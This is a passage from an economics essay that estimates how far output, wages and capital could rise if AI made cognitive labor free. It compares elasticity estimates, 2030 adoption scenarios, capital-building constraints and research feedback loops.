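where *A*, *N* and *K* are the amounts of effective cognitive labor, other labor and capital as multiples of today's. With all three at 1, output is 1.

First, suppose cognitive labor becomes free and nothing else changes. The first term vanishes and 1/*Y* is 0.626, so output is 1.6 times today's. Physical work becomes the scarce kind, and its pay rises to about 2.6 times today's level. Cognitive workers now earn nothing in their jobs, so they have a strong reason to leave.

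In the second case, all the displaced cognitive workers take up the remaining work. Physical jobs employed 37.6 percent of workers before and now employ everyone, so *N* rises to 1/0.376, or 2.66. The term for other labor falls from 0.226 to 0.085. Adding capital's 0.400 gives 0.485, and output is 2.1 times today's.

This economy is richer than ours, but the average wage is 40 percent lower because many more people share the same tools and buildings. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 17 percent, and owners of capital receive the rest. At σ = 0.2 the wage would fall by 98 percent, which is hard to take literally because few people would work for that.

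Capital would be so scarce at this point that each machine would earn more than four times what it does now. Korinek and colleagues assume that a machine normally earns 11.5 percent of its price each year before depreciation. That would rise to about 49 percent, so a new machine would pay for itself in roughly two years, and investors would soon add more of them.

The third step lets capital grow until its return is back to normal, which in this model happens when capital has grown in step with output. *K* then equals *Y*, and the equation becomes

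1/*Y* = 0.085 + 0.400/*Y*

In the solution, output is 7.1 times its present level. Labor's share is again 60 percent, and the average wage is also 7.1 times today's. Korinek and colleagues' exact solution for their own model yields the same figures, 2.1 and 7.1, when AI does all cognitive work at no cost.

There is a short formula for the third case as well. Since capital keeps pace, it no longer limits anything, and only labor's tasks matter. The result is the second limit from earlier, with the cognitive share of labor income, 62.4 percent, in place of the cognitive share of GDP:

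*Y* = (1/0.376)^(1/(1−σ)) = 2.66² = 7.1

This also makes the example comparable with Barnett's, whose function leaves out capital and so gives the same result as a model in which capital keeps pace. Both calculations use the same σ, so Barnett's 1.9 and the example's 7.1 differ only because of how much of labor's work is cognitive and how many displaced workers move. If 34 percent of the work were cognitive and all displaced workers moved, output would be 2.3 times today's. If 62.4 percent were cognitive and half of the displaced workers moved, it would be 4.9 times today's. If capital did not grow at all, Barnett's doubling would shrink to a gain of 40 percent.

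### What the sevenfold gain assumes

The largest assumption is that the additional capital gets built. Korinek and colleagues put the capital stock at about 3.5 years' worth of GDP. Raising it to 7.1 times its present size would require new buildings, vehicles and machines worth 21 years of current US GDP. Building them need not take 21 years, because the economy would grow in the meantime, but the work would itself require physical labor.

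Investors might also stop adding capital earlier if they want a higher return for holding so much more of it. In their scenarios, Korinek and colleagues assume that capital increases by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what it earns. If that relationship held for changes this large, output would level off at 5.7 times today's level instead of 7.1 times.

The example also assumes that displaced workers are as productive in their new jobs as the people already doing them. A 60-year-old lawyer who takes up roofing will probably be less productive than the average roofer. If displaced workers were only half as productive as their new colleagues, the sevenfold gain would fall to 4.9-fold, the same as if half of the displaced workers never worked again.

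No one can build more land, either. The third step treats the 40 percent of GDP that goes to owners as payment for things that firms can make more of, but it includes rent on land and income from minerals. If a tenth of this income, or 4 percent of GDP, pays for things whose supply is fixed (a guess for illustration), output would rise to 5.1 times its present level, and at σ = 0.2 it would not double. Energy would have a similar effect if its supply could not keep up.

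The table gives all of these cases as multiples of present output. The last three rows change the assumptions of the third.

| Case | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else adjusts | 1.6 | 1.12 |
| Displaced workers take up the remaining work | 2.1 | 1.25 |
| Capital also grows in step with output | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Displaced workers are half as productive | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| A tenth of capital income is for fixed resources | 5.1 | 1.9 |
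| Both of these | 3.9 | 1.8 |

In every row, the price of cognitive labor is zero, so its suppliers earn nothing from selling it. The gains go to the owners of whatever is still scarce, which is capital in the second row, labor in the third, and partly land once its supply is fixed. A supplier could collect some of the gains only by charging for cognitive labor, which would contradict the assumption that it is free.

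The ceiling also depends on the 37.6 percent of labor's work that people still have to do. Robots could take over some of this work, but free cognitive labor does not include them. They would have to be built as part of the building program, and the metal for them would have to be mined. If robots took over half of the remaining work at negligible cost, the sevenfold gain would become 28-fold at the same σ. If they took over all of it, labor would set no ceiling.

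## How easily cheap thinking replaces other inputs

If all other inputs stay fixed, free cognitive labor adds 12 percent to output at σ = 0.2, 59 percent at σ = 0.5 and an unlimited amount at σ = 1. Nobody has measured σ between cognitive labor and everything else. Economists have measured it for other pairs of inputs, such as labor and machines or graduates and non-graduates, and each side of the debate relies on the pairs it considers most similar to this one.

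Many of these estimates come from comparing relative pay with relative quantities:

ln(*w*₁/*w*₂) = constant − (1/σ) × ln(*L*₁/*L*₂)

Here *w* is the pay of each input and *L* its quantity. If the number of graduates rises by 10 percent relative to other workers and their relative pay falls by 5 percent, σ is about 2. A bigger fall in pay would mean employers had more trouble finding a use for the extra graduates, so σ would be lower. But other things also affect pay at the same time. If employers want more graduates for unrelated reasons, graduates' relative pay falls less and σ looks higher than it is.

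### Occupations, workers and machines

Task models usually set the elasticity of substitution at 0.5. Anders Humlum estimated roughly this value between groups of occupations, and Acemoglu and Restrepo used it in 2022. Grouping by occupation suits the question here fairly well, since accountants and bricklayers fall into different groups.

Far more estimates exist for substitution between labor and capital. Jones and Tonetti cite one by Young of 0.4 to 0.5 and one by Oberfield and Raval of 0.5 to 0.7. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for three problems: researchers publish some results more readily than others, some studies compare countries that differ in many other ways, and some ignore what theory implies about how much capital firms choose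 to use.

Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates of σ between capital and labor as upper limits on σ between tasks. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms do less of the work that needs people and also shift some of that work to machines. Only the first response depends on σ between tasks, but the estimates include both.

Jones and Tonetti lowered their own value from 0.5 in a January 2026 draft to 0.3 in the March draft. In January they described surveys such as the one by Gechert and colleagues as finding about 0.5, and in March they gave that survey's result as 0.3. The value of 0.2 that fits Jones's 19 percent gain is lower than any estimate in either draft. It is consistent with an upper limit of 0.3, but that limit doesn't show that 0.2 is correct.

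Firms with free cognitive labor could also switch to methods that use more thinking and less of other inputs, such as replacing a site visit with a video call or a crash test with a simulation. An elasticity of substitution that excludes these switches is too low for a forecast over decades, even if it is right for a fixed list of tasks.

Like *Hardware and Software*, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) assumes that physical action and cognitive input are complements, so neither model provides evidence for choosing between a σ of 0.2 and one of 0.9.

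### The computer test

Computing is the closest past example of nearly free thinking. Transistors per person have increased 100-million-fold since the 1970s, but Jones shows that information technology's share of US business income has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent since the 1980s. Jones and Tonetti report that this share rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. They interpret the fall as evidence that σ is below one, because buyers spent a smaller share of their income on computing as it became cheaper.

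The direction of the change supports them, but its size does not support a σ as low as 0.3. If computing power doubled every two years from 2000 to 2024, it became about 4,000 times as abundant. The table shows how that growth would have changed the 4.3 percent share if σ were constant.

| σ between computing and other inputs | Predicted share in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.001% |
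| 0.8 | 0.6% |
| 0.95 | 2.8% |
| 1 | 4.3% |
| 1.2 | 15% |
| Actual share | 3.0% |

The best fit for σ is about 0.95. Growth in transistors overstates growth in useful computing, since much of the extra power goes to things like smoother animations. But even if useful computing grew only a hundredfold, σ would be about 0.93.

Jones and Tonetti can reconcile the data with a low σ because in their model machines keep taking over new tasks. As each existing use of computers gets cheaper, it earns less income, but new uses add income. So σ may be 0.3 for a fixed list of uses and close to one over 24 years in which people kept finding new ones.

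Free cognitive labor might not find new uses as easily as computers did. Computers partly replaced one kind of thinking with another, because many of the tasks they took over, such as typing and bookkeeping, were cognitive. To raise output as much, free cognitive labor would have to reduce the need for physical work, machines and land. The computer test therefore probably overestimates σ.

### More code, fewer releases

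There is recent evidence on AI itself from programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers in the same week of the previous year. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that work unattended.

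| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Together, the three tools raised commits by about 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. This slightly exaggerates the gap. The study counts unattended agents as having no effect on releases because they cannot publish one themselves, but some of their work presumably ends up in releases. Without these agents, the gain in commits is about 145 percent, still nearly five times the gain in releases.

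To estimate σ, Demirer and colleagues model programming as a chain of six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as code review. They fit the model to the autocomplete data because autocomplete affects only the first stage. The best fit has a σ of 0.25. Autocomplete produced 3.3 times as much code, which with their values raises releases by 9 percent, while unlimited code would raise them by 9.5 percent.

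Supervised agents added another 20 percentage points. They could exceed the apparent ceiling because they also helped with later stages, such as combining changes and preparing them for review. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages as the tools improve, so the gap between code and releases may narrow.

The value of 0.25 also describes a different pair of inputs from the one that matters here. Releases are held up while people review code and decide what to publish, which is cognitive labor too. If all cognitive labor were free, these stages would no longer delay releases. The estimate also holds human effort at each stage fixed, but developers who write code faster can spend more time reviewing it.

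App stores provide better evidence about the limit. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, judging by the number of ratings. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not rise either. The extra apps may be poor, good ones may take longer to find an audience, or people may have limited time to spend on their phones. For σ to exceed one in the whole economy, buyers would have to want far more digital products, and so far there is no sign of this in the app stores.

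### Graduates and other workers

In an article for Epoch AI, Barnett argues that thinking and other inputs are substitutes. Since most remote work requires thinking, Barnett uses the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor as a stand-in for the elasticity between remote and other work. The article cites a review of 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most of the estimates are between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raises the typical value to about 4.

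That review appears to be *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), which reports a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2. An earlier draft by the same four economists, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (2021), came to the opposite conclusion. It used 729 estimates from 76 studies, with an average of 1.9, and corrected them to between 0.6 and 0.9 for the United States.

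The reversal comes mostly from how the economists treated publication bias. Most studies estimate 1/σ, as in the equation above, and then invert it. When the estimate of 1/σ is near zero, σ becomes enormous, and the values in the 2021 collection run from −437 to 1,000. Errors in the data push 1/σ toward zero, which makes σ look too high. In 2021 the economists thought that researchers also tended not to publish low or negative values of σ, so both problems made σ look too high. In the later version they looked for publication bias in 1/σ and found that researchers favor values clearly different from zero. This makes σ look too low, and the effect is stronger than that of the data errors.

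The later approach seems better because it looks for bias in the number most studies estimate. But the figure moved from below one to four when the same people reanalyzed much the same literature, so it is a weak basis for predicting a tenfold gain.

A bigger problem is that the split between graduates and non-graduates doesn't match the split between thinking and physical work. Surgeons and dentists are graduates who work with their hands, while many bookkeepers and call center workers have no degree. Graduates can also do jobs that don't need a degree. If a country has too many graduates, some will drive vans or wait tables, which raises the measured σ, but an AI model without a robot body can't do those jobs.

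### Working from home in 2020

Barnett's other evidence is the pandemic. About a third of US workers began working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Barnett thinks much of this fall may be due to the millions of people who stopped working altogether. If remote and in-person work were strong complements, such a sudden shift should have done much more damage. Barnett fitted a production function to the data and got a σ of 12.9, but warns readers to take the exact number with "a huge grain of salt".

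But working from home only changed where people did cognitive work. An accountant working at home did the same accounts as before. The economy had no more accounting per bricklayer than in 2019, so we can't use the episode to estimate what more accounting would be worth. The jobs that moved were also the easiest to move, and large government payments supported spending at the same time.

Barnett acknowledges a similar explanation, that output held up because many tasks could already be done remotely. Barnett argues that the conclusion would still hold, since AI could then take over more work. But the gain could be much smaller if this explanation is right. Even if cognitive labor received half of GDP, making it free would add only 35 percent to output at σ = 0.3 with other inputs fixed. At Barnett's preferred σ of 10, output would grow many times over.

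For the pessimistic case, Barnett takes σ = 0.5 from studies of substitution between food and other goods, reasoning that hardly anything is harder to replace than food. This is a sensible guess, but 0.5 is not a lower bound, since the corrected estimate for capital and labor is 0.3.

### Whether σ stays the same

Except for the computer test, these estimates come from changes far smaller than a thousandfold increase in thinking, and σ could rise or fall as thinking increases that much.

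The elasticity σ could fall as cognitive labor grows, because even digital products need some electricity, equipment and physical work. Suppose each dollar's worth of any product requires at least 5 cents' worth of these other inputs at today's prices. The economy now has 63 cents' worth of them for each dollar of GDP, so even if people bought only the most digital products, output could be at most 0.63/0.05, or 12.6, times its present level. A σ of 10 might describe the first few doublings of cognitive labor, but it could not hold up to Barnett's upper case, in which the formula gives 300 times present output.

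It could also rise, because cheap thinking can redesign products to use less of what is scarce. Suppose the town of architects and bricklayers can't replace bricklaying with blueprints, so σ is zero. It then gets a thousand times as many blueprints, and one is for a house that needs half as much bricklaying, so the town builds twice as many houses. An economist who saw only the totals would conclude that σ was about 0.8.

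In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey makes a related objection to Jones and Tonetti. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, but real firms have strong reasons to work on their bottlenecks. If cognitive labor were free, pay for physical work could more than double, and so could the reward for inventing a way to save an hour of it. Coey adds that machines may make people better at bottleneck tasks instead of replacing them, as when an AI model guides an apprentice electrician through a repair. Coey also doubts that parameter values fitted to the last 40 years or more will stay the same as AI improves, but admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them.

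One reply, from Jones and Tonetti's history of automation, is that people have long redesigned work around its bottlenecks. Their model includes this as new procedures for old tasks. They calculate that if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. Yet Jones notes in the slides that 150 years of automation, including electricity, engines and the internet, never pushed growth in US income per person much above 2 percent a year.

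The 87 percent depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when, a step that Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. The reply also doesn't account for why past redesigns were slow. They needed a great deal of expensive human thinking, and if that expense kept the pace slow, free cognitive labor would speed it up. The old pace is a better guide if the slow part was building and testing the machines.

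### Values for years and for decades

Over a few years, when most buildings, machines and product designs stay as they are, the evidence supports a σ of about 0.2 to 0.5. Humlum's estimate and most estimates for capital and labor are near the top of this range. The lower part relies on Jones and Tonetti's argument that σ is lower between tasks than between capital and labor, and more loosely on the coding study.

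Over decades, a value between 0.5 and just under 1 is more plausible. Firms can redesign products in that time, and the computer test gives about 0.95, which is probably too high for physical work. A value above 1 is possible if people's tastes shift far enough toward digital products, but neither the studies of graduates nor the pandemic provides good evidence for it.

The range of σ over decades still implies very different gains in output. With other inputs fixed, a thousandfold improvement in cognitive labor raises output by 59 percent if σ is 0.5 and nearly tenfold if σ is 0.95.

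As AI gets cheaper, the share of GDP spent on cognitive work done by people or machines should provide better evidence about σ. If that work becomes ten times as productive, the share should fall from 37 percent to 5.5 percent at σ = 0.5, but only to 34 percent at σ = 0.95.

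## How adoption and the building of capital spread the gain over time

The sevenfold gain from free cognitive labor at σ = 0.5 applies to an economy that has finished adjusting. Before then, AI has to become able to do all cognitive work, firms have to use it for all of that work, and the people it displaces have to find other jobs. The buildings, machines and power stations that a much larger economy needs also have to be built. Forecasts for a given year depend heavily on how long forecasters expect these changes to take.

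### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues include all of these delays in a model of the US economy up to 2030. It starts from a formula much like Acemoglu's, in which *e* is the share of labor's tasks that AI affects, *p* is the share of those tasks' instances that firms actually do with AI, and *a* is the log gain in productivity on each instance:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × *e* × *p* × *a*

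In the middle scenario this is

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent more TFP by the start of 2030.

All three scenarios begin in mid-2026 with *e* at 14 percent, based on how people use Claude at work, and *p* at 10 percent. The value of *p* is a judgment based on Census Bureau surveys. In late 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but most of them used it for few tasks and only some of the time. Both shares follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach their limits. The limit for *e* is all cognitive work, or 62.4 percent of labor's tasks.

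| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks that AI affects (*e*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances done with AI (*p*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Labor's work done with AI (*e* × *p*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on that work | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Part of it that AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
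| **Results for 2030** | | | |
| GDP above its path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| GDP growth per year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Capital above its path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56% |
| Average wage above its path without AI | 0.7% | 2.1% | 9.7% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment of cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

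Korinek and colleagues do not say how likely each scenario is. The modest one is close to Acemoglu's forecast, in which AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks. The extreme one requires the share of work done with AI to rise from 1.4 to 30 percent, about twentyfold, in three and a half years. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so no one can tell from 2026 data which is closest to reality.

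The public's expectations are near the middle. In August 2026 the same economists surveyed 10,980 US adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result was a GDP 8.6 percent above its path without AI. But people disagreed widely, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time on tasks suited to it and 49 percent expecting it to cut the time at least in half.

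### The capital that has to be built

In all three scenarios, extra capital adds more to GDP than the rise in TFP does. When AI takes over a contract review, the firm spends money on servers instead of a lawyer, and the lawyer needs equipment such as a desk or a truck in a new job. The larger the share of its work that AI does alone, the more capital the economy needs, even if the savings per task are the same.

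Investors supply this capital only if it earns more. In the model, they supply 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in its earnings. The next table shows how much the results depend on this assumption.

| Extra capital per 1% rise in its earnings | GDP, substantial | Average wage, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21% | −9% |
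| 3% | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32% | +10% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37% | +18% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43% | +30% |

When capital grows slowly, its owners earn a high return on what they already have, and the average wage can fall while GDP rises. With no extra capital, the same equations give a GDP gain of only about 2.5 percent in the substantial scenario, even if every displaced worker immediately found a new job.

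The middle value of 3 percent looks high for such a short period. Increasing the capital stock by 56 percent means adding capital worth two years of GDP. Investors would have to spend roughly an extra half of GDP every year to do that between mid-2026 and the start of 2030. Jones and Tonetti put ordinary investment at 20 percent of GDP. Even the substantial scenario would require an extra 13 or 14 percent of GDP every year.

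Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their value is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors worldwide can finance and builders can install in a year or two. Their model also treats all capital as a single good that loses 5 percent of its value a year. AI chips lose value much faster, so the same yearly spending on them corresponds to a smaller stock, though firms would have to replace it sooner. This makes the required building program less enormous than it looks, but a 32 percent gain by 2030 still seems too high for the AI progress the scenario assumes.

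AI companies are investing as if they expected a large gain. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a calculation by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, who assume that companies keep building data centers until one more would earn no profit. They infer from the amount of building that the companies expect productivity in the AI sector to rise by 170 percent. GDP in 2030 would then be 5 to 58 percentage points higher, depending on how large that sector becomes. The result measures what investors believe, and investors have been wrong about new technologies before. It also depends on assumptions about competition and the odds of a boom.

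### The workers who have to move

An accountant who loses their job can't immediately become an electrician. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed Americans who find a job moves between cognitive and other occupations. Korinek and colleagues model the difficulty of switching by discounting the time workers spend searching outside their own group. An hour that an unemployed accountant spends looking for a manual job counts for 17 percent of an hour spent looking for a cognitive one in the modest scenario, and 4 percent in the extreme scenario. They think switching would be harder if millions of people tried it at once.

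Pay for cognitive work also falls too slowly to keep everyone employed. If pay adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, it would be 42 percent below its path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed, and GDP would be 37 percent above its path without AI instead of 32 percent. If displaced workers could also move straight into other jobs, the model's equations give a GDP gain of about 44 percent. These delays reduce the GDP gain by about 12 percentage points in the extreme scenario, but by less than one point in the substantial one.

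Total labor income in the extreme scenario is almost exactly what it would have been without AI. Workers in construction, care and other manual jobs earn more, cognitive workers earn less, and the two changes nearly cancel. Income from capital is 81 percent higher, so owners of capital receive nearly all of the gain.

### From the extreme scenario to the limit

Even the extreme scenario is far from free cognitive labor. The next table removes one delay at a time, using the same model at σ = 0.5. Only the first row contains published results, and the other numbers are calculations from the model's equations.

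| What has happened | GDP as a multiple of its path without AI |
|---|---|
| Extreme scenario in 2030 | 1.3 |
| Displaced workers have found other jobs | 1.4 |
| Capital has grown until its return is back to normal | 1.6 |
| Firms use AI for every instance of the tasks it affects | 2.5 |
| AI affects all cognitive tasks | 3.6 |
| AI does those tasks at no cost | 7.1 |

The size of each step depends partly on the order in which the steps come, because each additional task AI takes over requires more capital and displaces more workers. Still, most of the distance to the limit comes from what AI can do, how widely firms use it and how cheap it is. Workers and capital matter more for how quickly the economy benefits from each improvement.

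The table also shows that growth of 15 percent a year would be temporary. If it continued after 2030, GDP would reach the sevenfold limit in twelve or thirteen years, and growth would then return to about 2 percent. Free cognitive labor by itself therefore has a level effect, which looks like a growth effect until GDP reaches the limit.

Growth could stay high for longer if robots took over physical work too, but Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. They also leave out most of the ways research could speed up further automation, so the model cannot produce explosive growth.

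The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published the paper, and the economists used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Anthropic has an interest in people believing that AI will transform the economy. But the paper includes every equation and input, and readers can enter their own numbers in an online version, so a skeptic can check how much each assumption contributes.

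### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti look much further ahead. They estimate how quickly machines took over tasks in the past and then simulate what happens if AI continues the pattern.

Their accounting begins with the moment when a firm replaces a person with a machine. The firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterward, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. For US private business since 1950, Jones and Tonetti break down yearly TFP growth as

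TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

1.2 ≈ −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6

The baseline includes people's own improvement and everything else that affects productivity. Machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, so a typical machine's lead over people doubled about 19 years after it took over a task.

These numbers depend on ChatGPT's estimate of how many tasks machines had taken over. By that estimate, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over an average of about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the estimated advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and something else would have to explain most of the growth.

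In the simulations, automation produces new ideas and the ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but only slowly, because the tasks that people still do hold it back. In the January 2026 draft, output per person is 4 percent above its old trend by 2040 and 19 percent above it by 2060. By 2100 output is about 2.5 times the old trend and growing by 4.3 percent a year.

The January draft states on its first page that "the numbers will change". The March draft uses a lower σ and revises the gain by 2060 to 13 percent. Even 13 percent may be more than the model implies, because the draft also says that growth rises only from 2 percent at the start to 2.5 percent by 2075. A rise that gradual would add about 7 percent to output by 2060 and would not add 13 percent until around 2075.

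The March draft adds a second simulation, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when output is about 2.4 times its old trend. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. No real economy can have infinite income, so the model must become inaccurate well before then.

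In slides from May 2026, Jones shows an even faster version, in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. But both versions start in 2020 with growth already above 4 percent a year. Since then, the US economy has grown that fast only in 2021, as it recovered from the pandemic, so for anyone who expects AI to bring this kind of growth, the dates need to be at least six years later.

### How fast machines take over the remaining tasks

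The gap between these forecasts comes mainly from the share of the remaining human tasks that they assume machines take over each year. For Korinek and colleagues, this rate follows from how the share of work that AI does alone changes between mid-2026 and 2030.

| Forecast | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.4% | 2.4% in 2030 |
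| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | 1.7% | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 2.4% | 5.4% in 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, everything improves like computers | 4.2% | nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 8.6% | 15.4% in 2030 |

The comparison is rough. Korinek and colleagues count only automation by AI, which comes on top of 2 percent ordinary growth, and they weight tasks by pay. Jones and Tonetti count all automation, weight tasks equally and measure growth per person. Jones and Tonetti's rates are also historical averages, while automation speeds up in their simulations. Even so, the forecasts with faster automation generally have faster growth, although Jones and Tonetti use a lower σ.

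Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about Jones and Tonetti's work, reaches a similar conclusion. The blogger expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to when robots will be able to do general labor as well as a typical person. The blogger expects this around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. After that, σ between human work and other inputs would hardly matter, because human work would no longer be the weak link.

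The argument is sound if the date is right, but the evidence for the date is thin. It is mostly AI's rapid progress in cognitive work, which the blogger expects to carry over to physical work. Yet the blogger also says that ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle in robotics. Even after engineers solve the hardware problems, factories would still have to build the robots, and the blogger expects energy to limit growth next.

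Other models of very fast growth also go beyond cognitive work. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links progress in computing power and algorithms to automation and then to the whole economy, and users can change its assumptions online. Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with GATE and with a 2024 analysis by Korinek and Suh, and group both with work on growth after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever people can. Jones and Tonetti list Korinek and Suh's analysis among those in which growth can explode once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Free cognitive labor would still leave people doing 37.6 percent of the work they do now, so the fastest growth in these models is not a forecast of what free cognitive labor could do without robots.

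Even if we knew when very capable AI would arrive, its economic effects would still be uncertain. Experts surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues disagreed mainly about those effects. The effects depend on adoption, investment and physical work, which could take years or decades after the AI is ready.

Fast growth also doesn't require every task to be automated quickly. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models firms that automate tasks by collecting data, and the last tasks always take a long time. The share of tasks left to people shrinks according to a power law, so it could be 10 percent after ten years, 5 percent after twenty and 2.5 percent after forty. In the model, growth still becomes explosive once the economy can keep adding capital, while wages stagnate in the long run.

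## Whether cheaper research raises the gain

The sevenfold limit for free cognitive labor assumes that technology stays the same. But some cognitive labor is research, and research changes technology. The United States spends about 3.5 percent of its GDP on research and development (R&D). If R&D were an ordinary activity, making it free would raise output by only about 7 percent at σ = 0.5, even if all the people and equipment it uses moved to other work. But in standard growth models, output per person keeps rising from one generation to the next only because of new ideas.

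Income shares leave out most of this value because a researcher's pay reflects what the employer can earn from a discovery. Other firms may copy the idea, and people may still use it a century later, but R&D spending includes none of their gains.

### The idea-production equation

Growth economists describe research with an equation that links the growth of ideas to the effort spent on finding them. In the version that Korinek and colleagues use, it is

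growth rate of ideas = ν × *R* / *T*^2.86

where *R* is research input, *T* is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive it makes each worker, and ν is a constant. If research input doubles, the stock grows twice as fast at first. But a stock that is 1 percent larger grows about 2.86 percent more slowly for the same research, because people tend to make the easier discoveries first. The 2.86 comes from estimates that Nicholas Bloom and three other economists published in 2020, converted to the units of this model.

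With this value, research input has to grow by 4.8 percent a year to keep ideas growing at 1.67 percent. Without AI, GDP grows by only 2 percent a year, so R&D's share of GDP has to keep rising, from 3.5 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2030.

If research input rises by 1 percent and stays there, ideas grow faster until the stock is 1/2.86 percent, or 0.35 percent, above its old path, and then growth returns to normal. Once capital has caught up, output is also 0.35 percent higher. The extra research costs 0.035 percent of GDP, so in the long run it adds ten times its cost to output.

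However, the long run takes a very long time to arrive. The next table uses the same equation to show the stock of ideas as a multiple of what it would have been without AI, if research input jumps to a higher level and stays there.

| Research input | After 10 years | After 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 times | 3.6 | 4.6 | 5.0 |

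The first row shows research input in 2030 under Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Most of the increase comes in the last two years, so the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent above its path without AI. In the substantial scenario, it is 0.2 percent above.

### If research grows only as fast as GDP

These small numbers depend on the assumption that AI makes research cheaper only as much as it makes everything else cheaper, even though research involves more thinking than most work. In the model, the country spends the same share of GDP on R&D with or without AI, and a unit of GDP always buys the same amount of research, so a 32 percent gain in GDP raises research input by 32 percent.

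The model also has no link from new ideas back to AI. Korinek and colleagues choose how fast AI improves in each scenario, and that choice already includes any help AI gives in improving itself. They call their estimates of AI's effect on innovation "likely a lower bound".

Even with these cautious assumptions, research matters much more after 2030. If free cognitive labor raised GDP to 7.1 times its present level, research input would rise 7.1-fold too. The new ideas would raise GDP further, which would increase the research budget again. Measured in logs, each round of this loop is 0.35 times the size of the one before, so all the rounds together come to 1/(1 − 0.35), or 1.54, times the first gain:

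7.1^1.54 ≈ 20

Output would eventually be about 20 times as high as without AI, instead of 7 times. The multiple would rise from 7 to 14 in about 18 years and reach 18 after 50 years. At σ = 0.2, the same loop would raise the gain from 3.4 times to 6.6 times. So the static limit is too low for any forecast over decades, even if AI does nothing special for research.

### When growth keeps accelerating

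The rounds get smaller because 0.35 is less than one. If each round of new ideas funded enough research to produce a larger round, growth would keep accelerating. Aghion, Jones and Jones studied this possibility for an economy in which machines take over finding ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarizes the finding that automated research could in principle make growth explode, but that the parts of the economy that are hard to improve still hold growth back.

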